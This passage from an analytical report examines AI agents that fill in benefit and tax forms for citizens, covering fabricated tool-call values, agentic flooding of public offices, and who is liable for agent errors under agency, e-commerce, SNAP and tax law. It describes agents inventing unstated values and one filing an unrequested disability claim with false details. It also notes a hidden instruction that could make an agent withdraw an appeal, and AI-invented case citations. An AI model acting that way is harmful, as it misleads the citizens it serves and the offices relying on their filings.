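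The most useful figures on invented facts come from medical research software. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine models small enough to run on a single graphics card, giving them requests to carry out by calling one of 157 tools. A tool call is much like a form, with named fields that the agent has to fill. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one value that the user had never given. In the 174 requests that deliberately left out a value the tool required, the worst setting invented it 62.1% of the time and the most accurate one 27.6%. Large commercial models may do better, and a benefit form is not a tool for analysing scans, but an agent filling in the form faces the same choice of whether to invent a value when a citizen forgets to mention her rent.

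Tzanis and Klontzas also built agents that cannot invent a value. Ordinary code extracts the possible values from the request and the tool's description, and the model only chooses among them. If a required value is missing, the agent asks for it. In 10,888 calls these agents never used an invented value, although they sometimes put a real one in the wrong field. A provider of form-filling software could adopt much the same design.

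An agent can also fail to reach the form. In RADAR, agents had to find each country's birth certificate service and get as far as the login, while chatbots answered questions about 20 services. On scales of 0 to 10, the chatbots scored an average of 2.37 points higher than the agents. The gap was 4.77 points in the United Arab Emirates, even though Abu Dhabi has one of the most ambitious state assistants. Some of the web browsing ran from a single location in the United States, which may have lowered the scores of countries whose websites treat foreign visitors differently. The chat scores rewarded answers that cited official sources, even if some details were wrong, and the agents never filled in a form, so RADAR measures the risk that an agent gets stuck but not the risk that it files something false.

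### How small errors add up

A form is wrong if any answer on it is wrong. If an agent gets each field right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fill in a 20-field form without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 50-field form about 61% of the time. To get 99% of 20-field forms entirely right, it would have to get each field right about 99.95% of the time.

In practice, an agent's mistakes tend to cluster in the same forms. If an agent gets 1% of fields wrong but all its mistakes fall in a few forms, as many as 99% of 20-field forms could be faultless. If it never makes more than one mistake per form, only 80% are. With web search, GPT-6 got 88.6% of individual figures right. If its mistakes had been independent, only about 9% of returns with 20 figures would have been faultless, but it got 66% of returns right. Mistakes cluster partly because a wrong figure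 carries over into every later line that depends on it. Most people would get a correct return, and a minority would get one with several mistakes.

Repeated reports are similar. An agent that makes a random mistake in one report out of a hundred has a 77% chance of getting all 26 fortnightly reports in a year right, but an agent that has misunderstood the rule, like the one that averaged the woman's earnings, gets every report wrong.

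If 100,000 people filed 20-field forms using an agent that fills in each field correctly 99% of the time, about 18,000 of the forms would contain a mistake. People who fill in forms themselves misunderstand different things, but a single product can apply the same misreading to everyone in the same circumstances, and an update can introduce it for all of them on the same day. That makes the harm larger but also easier to correct, provided somebody can tell which filings came from that product.

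### When many filings arrive at once

Public offices can also struggle with error-free filings if there are too many of them or they are too long. Schmitz and colleagues study this problem, known as agentic flooding, and count chatbots that can search the web as agents.

To find cases, they scanned 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, taxes and the courts. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might have seen a surge. Models then researched and criticised the candidates in up to five rounds, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. Each case had to meet three conditions:

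- There was a plausible way for AI to make filing cheaper.
- There was evidence that the number or complexity of filings had changed.
- A government body or another reputable source had attributed the change to AI.

The 84 qualifying cases came from 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as news organisations or professional publications, did so in the other 26. In 87% of the cases, the surge depended on models producing legally sophisticated text cheaply. Filings became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half.

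The caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People now challenge refusals more often because it has become easy, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that they win more often. The courts still have to read what they receive, so weak claims may make people with strong cases wait longer.

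In Brazil, people used AI-generated medical certificates to apply for temporary disability benefit. Schmitz and colleagues class this as bad faith. An applicant who orders a false certificate commits fraud, but an agent that makes up a rent figure may deceive the citizen as well as the office. The two can look alike to an official, so a campaign against fraud could also catch people whose software made a mistake.

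The study doesn't show that AI caused these surges. Economic conditions and changes in policy also affect how many people file, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for the volume of filings over time. The study included only cases in which a public statement blamed AI, which made the selection stricter, but officials can be wrong about the cause.

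It also does not show how common flooding is. The researchers collected only positive cases and did not measure what share of all services they had examined. Countries differ in how openly they discuss administrative problems, and the models that searched for cases may work better in some languages than others. The requirement for public attribution probably excluded many real surges and may have let in some false ones. The 84 cases make it plausible that flooding is widespread, but nobody can use them to estimate, for example, what share of courts have the problem.

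### How governments respond, and whom friction shuts out

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, often with a minor measure such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues group the more substantial measures by type.

| Response | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Making filing harder (friction) | 14 (17%) | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
| Redesigning the service | 13 (15%) | South Korea introduced a way to verify court case numbers |
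| Using AI in processing | 21 (25%) | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated certificates |

Fees, rate limits and identity checks are all classed as friction, without separate counts. Fees are quick to introduce where people can already pay online, and Australia considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications. Rate limits stop somebody from filing fifty times, but not from sending a 4,000-page letter.

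Identity checks help an office enforce limits on claims per person and stop people from filing under invented names. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most at risk, partly because the office can then fill in information it already holds. That would leave fewer fields for an agent to get wrong. But an agent using a real citizen's login passes the check, and limits per person won't reduce the total if a million people each send one claim.

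Governments can also add friction for the intermediaries. In the Netherlands, people can object to the value their municipality puts on their home for tax purposes, and companies were filing these objections as a business. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request. This reduces the incentive to file in bulk and leaves homeowners free to object themselves.

Redesign usually takes longer. Replacing an open text box with structured questions makes filings shorter and easier to process, and a state that already has the necessary data can sometimes pay a benefit without an application. Such reforms may need new laws and cooperation between agencies. The redesigns in the study were all small. South Korea's check on case numbers presumably helps courts deal with documents that cite nonexistent cases.

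Offices that used AI themselves mostly used it for a single step, such as sorting comments on local plans in Britain or spotting false certificates. Wider use could greatly increase their capacity, but the law limits automated decisions.

A government can also reduce what people stand to gain, by cutting the benefit, narrowing eligibility or fining unsuccessful applicants. It may face pressure to do this even if every claim is valid, since many budgets assume that some entitled people will never apply. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its budgets on past rates of take-up. If agents helped everyone claim what they are entitled to, spending would rise.

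Schmitz and colleagues expect existing measures to stop most flooding. They base this largely on earlier surges in demand, such as mass comment campaigns, and did not measure whether the responses in their own cases worked. Adding friction is the most likely response in an emergency because it is fast.

Adding barriers to applying is also the response most likely to keep out people with valid claims. Fees deter people with little money, and online hurdles deter people less comfortable with computers. An in-person appointment is hard for someone who is ill or can't leave work. These are often the people with the most to gain from a benefit and from an agent that could help them claim it. Some barriers, such as the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, no longer reliably stop machines. A claims company can also pay a fee and buy a more capable agent, while a poor applicant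 who can afford neither may give up.

Blocking all automated visitors would also cut off agents that citizens use honestly. If the website doesn't give the agent an explanation it can pass on, the citizen may learn of the block only after missing a deadline.

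## Whether the agent's statement counts as the citizen's own

When an AI agent fills in a form for a citizen, existing rules mostly treat the statement as the citizen's own, as they would if an accountant had filled it in. The legal basis is different, because the law of agency applies to the accountant but software cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

### How a human agent binds someone else

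In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, sets out three ways an agent's act can bind the principal.

Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on what the principal has told the agent. If the woman with alternating earnings had asked an accountant to report them every fortnight, the accountant would have had actual authority to send the reports, and an honest mistake in a figure would not have removed that authority.

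Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose the woman dismisses the accountant but doesn't tell the office, which still has her letter naming him. His next report binds her, because the office is reasonably relying on that letter. His own claim to represent her would not be enough to bind her.

A principal who learns of an unauthorised act and accepts it has ratified it, and is in the same position as if they had authorised it from the start. To ratify an act, they must know the important facts, and they can't accept only the parts that suit them. For example, the man who asked for help with his heating bills ended up with a disability claim too. If a human adviser had sent that claim unasked, the man could disown it. But if he found out what the payments were for and kept them, he would probably have ratified the claim, including its false description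 of constant pain.

Ratification can also come too late. In 1994 the US Supreme Court dismissed a petition that the Federal Election Commission had filed on time but without authority. The Solicitor General, who had the authority, approved the petition only after the deadline. A citizen could lose an appeal in the same way if an adviser lodged it without asking and the citizen approved it too late.

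### Why the law treats software as an instrument

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only persons can be principals or agents. A person is an individual, an organisation, a government or anything else that can hold rights and owe duties. According to the official comment, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

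There are practical reasons not to treat a program as a legal agent. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and may have to compensate an outsider after claiming authority they didn't have. If the law treated a program as an agent and the program exceeded its authority, the outsider would have a claim against something that cannot pay.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 2012 case about an online flight booking. The customer had typed "not yet known" as the second passenger's name, and the airline's system had confirmed it. The court ruled that a declaration sent by computer comes from the person using the system. In Singapore, a working group of more than 20 lawyers started from the position that AI agents are not legal persons, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from IMDA, the state's media and technology regulator.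 The group considered agency law only briefly before turning to contract and negligence. Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI systems, but Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that targeted changes to existing liability law would be enough.

Treating software as an instrument can leave a citizen worse off than if a human had helped. The man with the heating bills could disown a disability claim that a human adviser made for him without authority. Software treated as an instrument has no authority to exceed, so he would need another reason to disown a claim it made.

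### Rules written for electronic commerce

The most detailed American rules are in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some version. It calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but the official comments describe the program as "a tool" of the person who uses it. Under section 9, a record is attributed to a person if it resulted from their act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's tools as the person's own. Under section 14, two programs can make a contract even if no individual knew about it, because the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine. The commissioners foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic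 agent".

Section 10 lets a person escape the effect of a mistake only if they made it themselves while dealing with somebody else's machine, and the machine gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the mistake promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it.

Suppose a citizen enters her earnings as 60 instead of 600 in an office's automated form that has no confirmation page. If section 10 applied, she could undo the report, provided she had not spent the extra benefit. If her own agent made the error, section 10 would not cover it, and the ordinary law of mistake would apply.

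The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for states to copy into their own law. It expressly covers systems whose output nobody can fully predict. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who gained from the action. With a citizen's agent, most of these factors point to the citizen, although the provider controls much of how the agent operates. The words "for that purpose" might also help the man with the heating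 bills, who used his agent only to get a heating grant.

Article 8, which states can leave out, deals with unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

In the averaged-earnings case, the woman might meet the first condition if the provider had promised accurate fortnightly reports. She would probably fail the second, because a report of 600 looks ordinary. Her case would be stronger if the office already held payroll data showing 0 or 1,200 for the same fortnight, or if the agent had reported 60,000.

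### Whether these rules fit a filing

UNCITRAL wrote its rules for contracts, although the guide suggests that the underlying ideas may be useful elsewhere. Newer European work also concerns contracts. The European Law Institute adopted rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted terms for companies in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The American statute is wider because it applies to dealings between two or more persons in "governmental affairs" as well as in business, so its rule for attributing a record to a person may well cover a benefit claim to a state office. But section 14 is about forming contracts, and a benefit claim is not an offer that the office is free to accept or refuse.

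A filing typically contains a request and statements of fact. Contract rules suit the request fairly well. If a citizen tells her agent to file an appeal and it does so on the last day, she wants the appeal to count as hers. Article 5 of the Model Law prevents anyone from treating a contract as invalid solely because no human reviewed it, and a similar rule for filings would protect her.

The rules are less suited to statements of fact. A company whose software orders 1,000 parts may owe the price of them, because the order creates the debt. A report of earnings does not create an entitlement. The woman was due 12,350 for the year whatever her agent reported, so disowning the reports would not entitle her to the extra 1,950. Disowning them would have more bearing on whether she had met her duty to report and whether the office could accuse her of making a false statement.

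Such an accusation often depends on what the person knew, which is hard to establish when software chose the words. The IMDA group discussed *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about automated cryptocurrency trades. After a technical failure at an exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the other side had known of the mistake. Most of the judges asked what the program's author had known when writing it, found that he had not known of any such mistake, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a mistake.

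As IMDA points out, looking at the programmer's knowledge is difficult with an AI agent, which may do things the programmer never considered. It makes even less sense for a benefit claim, where the programmer works for the provider and has never heard of the claimant. The woman knew what she earned but not what her agent reported, and the provider's staff knew neither, so nobody knew that the reports were false. An office could count everything in the agent's files as her knowledge, but that would treat a software mistake as a lie by her.

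### What a signed certification adds

Many forms require the applicant to certify that the contents are true. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required one adult in each household applying for SNAP, the main American food assistance programme, to certify under penalty of perjury that the application was true. American taxpayers also declare that they have examined their return and that it is true to the best of their knowledge and belief.

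Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person uses "with the intent to sign the record". Clicking "I agree" at the end of an order normally qualifies, but using a digital key only to gain access does not. A citizen who logs in and hands the session to an agent has therefore not yet signed anything.

It is less clear whether the tick counts as hers if the agent then ticks the declaration while she is asleep. One of the official examples supports treating it as hers. In that example, a computer programmed by its owner to reorder stock sends a purchase order in the owner's name, and both the order and the signature count as the owner's. But a purchase order is a commitment to pay, which people can make in advance, whereas the taxpayer's declaration states that the signer has already done something. If the agent ticks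 a box stating that she has examined the return and she has never opened it, the declaration is untrue even if every figure is right.

A citizen who never saw the form their agent submitted, and did not know it contained a declaration, is in a different position from someone who signs without reading. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of a contract she had signed but not read. She could have read the contract, whereas the citizen had no opportunity to read the form. Someone who approved a summary is in between, and has arguably certified only what the summary showed.

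A form that an agent submits can probably count as the citizen's filing even if she has certified nothing. The office can process it and correct any wrong figures, but it has little reason to treat the form's declaration as evidence that she knew the figures were wrong.

Arguing that she never signed may also backfire. A household can start a SNAP application with just a name, an address and a signature, and an authorised representative can sign for it. Without a valid signature, the office could say it never received an application, and the household might lose benefits for the weeks before it filed a new one.

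### The rule for human helpers in food assistance

SNAP has an explicit rule for mistakes by human helpers. A household can appoint an authorised representative from outside the household to apply and report changes for it. Under section 273.2(n) of the federal regulations (eCFR), the state agency must tell the household that it will be liable for any "overissuance" (overpayment of benefits) that results from wrong information the representative gives. California applies the same rule, according to *Authorized representatives* in the CalFresh Guide, a reference on the state's version of SNAP.

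It would be easy to extend this to AI agents, but the rule comes with safeguards that would not carry over.

| Rule for a human representative | If the helper is an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Must be an adult who knows enough about the household's circumstances | Software does not qualify |
| A responsible member of the household must appoint the representative in writing | The office may never learn that the household had help |
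| The office must warn the household that it will be liable for the representative's errors | The rule requires no warning |
| The office can bar a representative who knowingly gave false information for up to a year | There is no representative to bar |
| The office can limit how many households one representative acts for | One product can serve any number |

California also checks who the representative is. LSNC, a legal aid organisation in the north of the state, notes that the county may deny an application if it cannot verify the identity of both the representative and the responsible household member.

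The representative may be liable as well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), those responsible for repaying an overpayment included any person connected to the household, such as an authorised representative, who caused it. If the helper is software, the household has no second debtor unless a court treats the software's provider as connected to the household.

The duty to warn has an exception for people in drug and alcohol treatment centres and other group homes that act as their representatives. People in the treatment centres have to apply through a representative, and a separate rule makes the centre liable for overissuances while they live there. The household therefore seems to be liable partly because it chose the helper. That reasoning fits someone who picked an agent from several on the market much better than someone whose only practical way to apply was through the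 state's own agent.

### Two cases about helpers who cost people a hearing

A citizen can also lose the chance to be heard if their agent misses a notice. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic message as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no person is aware of it. If a similar rule governed notices from public offices, a hearing notice could take effect once it reached an inbox that only the agent reads.

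In *Al-Mehdawi* (1990), an Iraqi student in Britain appealed against deportation. His solicitors sent the hearing date to an address he had left, so he did not attend, and the adjudicator dismissed the appeal. The letter about the result went to the old address too, and he missed the deadline for a further appeal. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to quash the decision. Lord Bridge reasoned that procedural fairness concerns how the decision-maker behaves, and the adjudicator had done nothing wrong. He concluded that people who entrust a case to advisers and lose the chance to be heard through the advisers' fault cannot complain of unfairness.

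The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *SZFDE* (2007). A Lebanese family had asked a tribunal to review the refusal of their refugee claim. Their adviser posed as a solicitor and registered migration agent, although he had lost the right to practise as either. To hide his illegal practice, he told the mother not to attend the hearing, and the tribunal decided against the family in her absence. The High Court set the decision aside. Parliament had required the tribunal to offer a hearing, and the adviser's fraud had prevented that requirement from working, so he had deceived the tribunal as well as the family. The judges added that bad or negligent advice would not normally be enough to overturn a decision.

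An AI agent that overlooks a notice has not committed fraud, so on a literal reading the citizen loses under both decisions. The case for accepting that result is that she chose the agent, the office treated her properly, and decisions have to become final at some point. If software errors were enough to reopen a case, anyone who lost could blame an agent, and the office would struggle to disprove the claim without the agent's logs. But *Al-Mehdawi* has limits. In 2007 the English Court of Appeal struck down a rule that forced immigration judges to decide asylum appeals in the appellant's absence, in cases where people had missed hearings because of their representatives' failings.

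The argument for extending *SZFDE* is that the mother missed her hearing because she believed something false about it, and she would have missed it even if the adviser had made an honest mistake. An agent that wrongly tells a citizen she need not attend has the same effect on her and on the tribunal. The student in *Al-Mehdawi* could at least sue his solicitors for negligence, but a citizen may have little chance of recovering anything from a provider whose terms exclude liability.

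*Al-Mehdawi* fits ordinary errors better, mainly because the Australian court in *SZFDE* relied on fraud to keep its exception narrow. Extending the exception to every honest mistake would leave few decisions secure. But some agent errors result from someone's dishonesty. If somebody hides an instruction in a document that makes the agent withdraw an appeal, a court could apply *SZFDE* almost directly. *Al-Mehdawi* also rests on the assumption that the office did nothing wrong, which may not be true if its website silently blocked the agent from filing.

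Under German social law, a citizen who misses a statutory deadline through no fault of her own can ask the office to restore it, but a representative's fault counts as hers. Since software is not a representative, the office would presumably have to ask whether she was careless to rely on it. She might succeed if the agent had falsely confirmed filing the appeal, but probably not if she had ignored its warning that the appeal was still unsent.

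## When the citizen must repay or is penalised for an agent's error

If a filing that counts as the citizen's own contains a mistake, the public office corrects its decision whether or not she was at fault. It may also recover any overpayment. Many schemes allow this even when she was not at fault, although some let an innocent person keep the money. A penalty normally requires at least carelessness, and a finding of fraud requires that she knew the filing was false.

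Even the correction can be disputed. The woman whose agent averaged her earnings owes 1,950 only if the office corrects both the fortnights it underpaid and those it overpaid. If it corrects only the 13 overpaid fortnights, it will demand 300 for each, or 3,900 in total. This could happen in American food assistance (SNAP), because states generally restore missed benefits only if the agency caused the loss. The debt may also not exist, as with many that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised.

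### Repaying the 1,950 under three schemes

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. By law, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may recover any of it paid above a person's entitlement. In *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL*, the Upper Tribunal decided that this applies however the overpayment arose, so the woman would owe the 1,950 even if an official had averaged her earnings. Official errors led to overpayments for 370,000 claimants in the year to March 2021, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *High Court Allows Judicial Review Claim on Universal Credit Overpayment Recovery*.

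She could ask DWP to waive the debt. The factors in its guide include the household's finances and the effect of repayment on the debtor's health, according to CPAG (2025), a British child poverty charity. If DWP refused, she could not take the refusal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals. The Upper Tribunal held in *BN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* that the lower tribunal has no power over the decision to recover. She would need judicial review, in which a court examines whether the department acted lawfully. A claimant known as K won such a case in the High Court. DWP had assured K that the payments were correct, and Williams, writing for CPAG, explains that this made the overpayment unrecoverable. The same assurance from a citizen's agent would presumably not help, because the agent cannot make promises for the department.

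Older British benefits have a narrower rule, under which the office can recover an overpayment only if it resulted from somebody misrepresenting or failing to disclose a material fact (CPAG, 2026). An official's mistake alone therefore normally creates no debt, and the claimant can appeal against the decision that the money is recoverable. The rule would not protect the woman, because even an innocent misrepresentation is enough, and each of her 26 reports contained one. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Debate* records a proposal by Baroness Lister to stop DWP from recovering some Universal Credit overpayments, but that proposal also covered only official errors.

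US Social Security, which pays retirement and disability benefits, is more forgiving. Under the Social Security Administration's *When waiver may be applied and how to process the request*, the agency may not recover an overpayment from a person who was not at fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the benefit or be "against equity and good conscience". The first condition mainly covers people who need the money for ordinary living expenses. The second covers, for example, someone who signed a lease relying on the payments.

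To show that she was without fault, the woman would have to persuade the agency that she neither knew nor should have known that the reports or the payments were wrong. Officials consider a person's age, intelligence and any physical, mental, educational or language limitations, a list that also appears in the Social Security Administration's *20 CFR 404.510* (2016). She never saw the reports, which helps her case. But her benefit stayed at 550 while her pay varied between 0 and 1,200, and if her award letter had explained that each fortnight counts separately, an official might conclude that she should have noticed. An official could reach the opposite conclusion about someone with the same agent and the same figures who read little English.

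The agency has also made waivers easier for a whole group at once. It suspended some manual work during the pandemic and later set up a separate procedure for the overpayments that resulted. An office could do something similar for everyone who used a particular faulty agent, but the case would be weaker because the pandemic overpayments resulted from the agency's own decisions.

SNAP sorts overpayments by cause but recovers all of them. The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes agency errors, inadvertent household errors (misunderstandings and unintended mistakes by the household) and intentional violations. Every adult in the household at the time is liable. The 1,950 overpayment would most likely be an inadvertent household error, for which states normally deduct 10% of the benefit. The woman's correct payments alternate between 700 and 250, so she would lose 95 every four weeks and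 finish repaying after about 19 months. The rate is 20% for an intentional violation, and a first violation also disqualifies the person from benefits for a year.

An agent can create a SNAP debt for its user even if every figure it enters is correct. When a household receives excess benefits while waiting for a hearing decision, the Oklahoma Department of Human Services counts the excess as household error. If an agent appeals against every cut and asks for payments to continue in the meantime, its user must repay the difference whenever an appeal fails.

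| Cause of the 1,950 | Universal Credit | Social Security | SNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent averaged her earnings | She owes it all, unless DWP waives it | She can keep it if she was without fault and recovery would cause hardship or be unfair | She owes it all, as a household error |
| An official averaged her earnings | She owes it all, unless DWP waives it | The same test applies | She owes it all, as an agency error |
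| She knew the average was wrong and had the agent report it | She owes it all and risks a penalty or prosecution | She owes it all and cannot get a waiver | She owes it all and loses benefits for a year |

### When an agent files late

American tax law penalises late returns separately from wrong ones. The penalty is 5% of the tax due for each month or part of a month that the return is late, up to 25%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent unit inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Somebody who owes $4,000 and files five months late pays another $1,000. If the delay was fraudulent, the penalty is 15% a month, up to 75%. A taxpayer escapes the penalty if she had reasonable cause, which means she took ordinary care and still could not file on time.

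In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor hired a lawyer to file an estate's tax return, but the lawyer's office left the deadline off its calendar and filed three months late. The US Supreme Court upheld the penalty. It accepted that a client can reasonably rely on a lawyer's view of whether tax is due, because most people can't judge that for themselves, but reasoned that anyone can find out a deadline and make sure it is met.

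Wayne Lee's accountant failed to file his tax returns for three years running, and the IRS charged Lee more than $70,000 in penalties. It also refused to apply his first-year overpayment to his tax for the next two years, according to Justia's *Wayne Lee v. USA* (2023). Lee argued that *Boyle*, a case about a paper return, did not govern his. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit disagreed and applied the same rule to electronic filing. Under that rule, reliance on an agent, "without more", is not reasonable cause, according to the opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023).

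The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants Congress to change this. Its proposal, *Extend Reasonable Cause Defense for the Failure-to-File Penalty* (2022), would extend the defense to taxpayers who rely on preparers to file electronically. One argument for it is that federal rules require preparers to file electronically unless they expect to handle ten returns or fewer, so most of their clients can no longer take a finished return to the post office themselves, as they could in 1985.

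*Boyle* fits AI agents uncomfortably well. If a website blocks the agent on the last day, the citizen would probably have to pay the penalty, because she could have checked whether the return had gone through. The outcome is less clear if the agent falsely told her that the office had accepted the return. She could argue that the false confirmation is the "more" that Lee lacked, but a court might answer that she should have asked for the office's own receipt.

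### When the figures are wrong

An American taxpayer who files on time but substantially understates the tax can face a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Reliance on someone else is a better excuse for this than it is for filing late. Courts generally accept it if the adviser was competent and the taxpayer supplied all the necessary information and relied on the advice in good faith. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a law blog, describes a recent case in which the Tax Court excused a couple who had relied on alliantgroup, a large adviser on research tax credits. The person relied on need not always be a professional. In *Janangelo*, which Freeman Law summarises, the court excused a wife who had left the couple's joint returns to her husband, but held him liable for a fraud penalty.

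Taxpayers who blame their software have mostly lost. Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Isolated Transcription Errors and Tax Preparation Software* (2012) cites three such cases, *Bunney*, *Lam* and *Anyika*, which rest on the idea that a program is only as good as the information the taxpayer enters. In *Broderick v. Comm'r*, the Tax Court likewise called tax software "only an aid". Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* describes the case of the Busches, who typed in $21,201.25 of mortgage interest. Their program dropped the decimal point and claimed a deduction of $2,120,125. They still lost, because they had not reviewed the return, on which the erroneous deduction was the largest figure.

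In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the US Tax Court spared Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, a $1,859 penalty for an error he made using tax software. His wife had received interest from her mother's estate, reported on a form he had never seen before. He upgraded to a more sophisticated version of the software to handle it, but made a mistake entering the data, and the interest did not show up properly. The couple understated their tax by $9,297. Olsen relied on a regulation under which an isolated mistake in copying or calculating does not normally rule out reasonable care. The Progressive Accountant's *Man Blaming TurboTax Beats IRS* notes that the couple still had to pay the tax itself. The court's opinion expressly cannot serve as precedent.

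The reasoning in most of these cases does not fully apply to AI agents. A court can tell the user of a form-filling program that the program depends on careful entry, because the user entered the figures, but an agent reads the payslips and enters the figures itself. The duty to review applies much better. A citizen who approves a return with a seven-figure deduction has no more excuse than the Busches had, even if the agent entered the number. But she would not catch a subtle error, such as the use of the wrong year's poverty line, unless she knew as much tax law as the agent was supposed to know.

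For now, American taxpayers should not expect an agent to count as a professional adviser. *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause* (Wood, 2026) reports the Taxpayer Advocate Service's view that relying on AI advice without having a tax professional check it is unlikely to be reasonable. That view comes from *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), which is general guidance about chatbots giving advice and does not bind a court. Wood also writes that larger errors are harder to excuse. A taxpayer who was paid $300,000 might innocently copy the wrong figure if the client reported $285,000 to the IRS, but this would be harder to believe if the client's form showed $300.

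Britain bases its tax penalties on the taxpayer's conduct. According to ICAEW's *Suspension of penalties for a one-off tax error*, the penalty for a careless error in a return is between 0% and 30% of the tax at stake. It is higher for a deliberate error, especially one the taxpayer concealed. A taxpayer who took reasonable care pays no penalty. The same applies when an adviser made the mistake, provided the client satisfies HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, that she took reasonable care to avoid it. HMRC can suspend a penalty for carelessness for up to two years if this would encourage the taxpayer to avoid further such penalties. Suspension would suit a citizen whose agent keeps repeating a mistake, since HMRC could make it conditional on her checking each return before the agent submits it.

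Two recent cases show what reasonable care involves. In *Hill and McCracken v HMRC* (2026), the Upper Tribunal upheld a finding that two men had no reasonable excuse for not complying with HMRC's demands for information, even though they had followed an adviser. According to Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC*, neither man had queried HMRC's repeated warnings or asked for clarification when the advice changed. A citizen who lets her agent answer warning letters without reading them herself would be in much the same position. In *Delphi*, directors had ignored a recommendation to seek independent tax advice. Simmons & Simmons' *Tax penalties for “carelessness” and “deliberate inaccuracy”* reports that the tribunal thought this careless but still cancelled the penalty. The test was whether they had taken care to avoid inaccuracies in the return, and the return reflected a reasonable view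 of the law. By the same logic, somebody who chose an AI agent carelessly but checked its return properly should escape a penalty.

### Arguments that AI wrote

The rulings that do mention AI concern people who used it to argue with the tax authority after something had gone wrong. Felicity Harber had not told HMRC that she owed capital gains tax on a property, and appealed against a penalty of £3,265. She cited nine cases that taxpayers had supposedly won, but none of them existed. Several contained the American spelling "favor", and one resembled a real case that the taxpayer had lost. According to the Law Gazette, the tribunal accepted that she did not know the cases were false or how to check them, but she lost the appeal in 2023.

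In *Gunnarsson* (2025), a taxpayer relied on cases that AI had invented, and the Upper Tribunal ruled that he had to repay pandemic support. Bodrul Zzaman used AI to fight a £2,500 child benefit charge, and the tribunal found his arguments irrelevant, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes *Clinco*, a 2026 case in which the US Tax Court encountered invented citations. The case was about a restaurant owner who was himself an attorney. An appeal made with AI can still succeed. Tax Journal noted that R Huish used it and won against HMRC's assessments for the child benefit charge in January 2026.

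In these cases the person had filed, or failed to file, before AI was involved. Courts do not yet appear to have decided whether relying on an AI agent to prepare a return can excuse a penalty. *Harber* suggests that a tribunal may believe a person who did not understand what the software had produced, but that belief only spared the taxpayer an accusation of dishonesty and did not excuse her failure to notify HMRC.

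### The clients of Apostle Accounting

British tax-refund firms are the closest human precedent for an agent that files for thousands of people. Apostle Accounting, in Suffolk, claimed refunds for employees' work expenses and kept 20% plus VAT, or 24% in all. Dennis Lucas, a delivery driver for UPS, heard that colleagues had each received about £3,000 and signed up. Apostle asked for no receipts. It emailed him a total with no breakdown, and he approved it without knowing that Apostle was filing tax returns for him. It sent four, claiming several thousand pounds a year for travel and meals.

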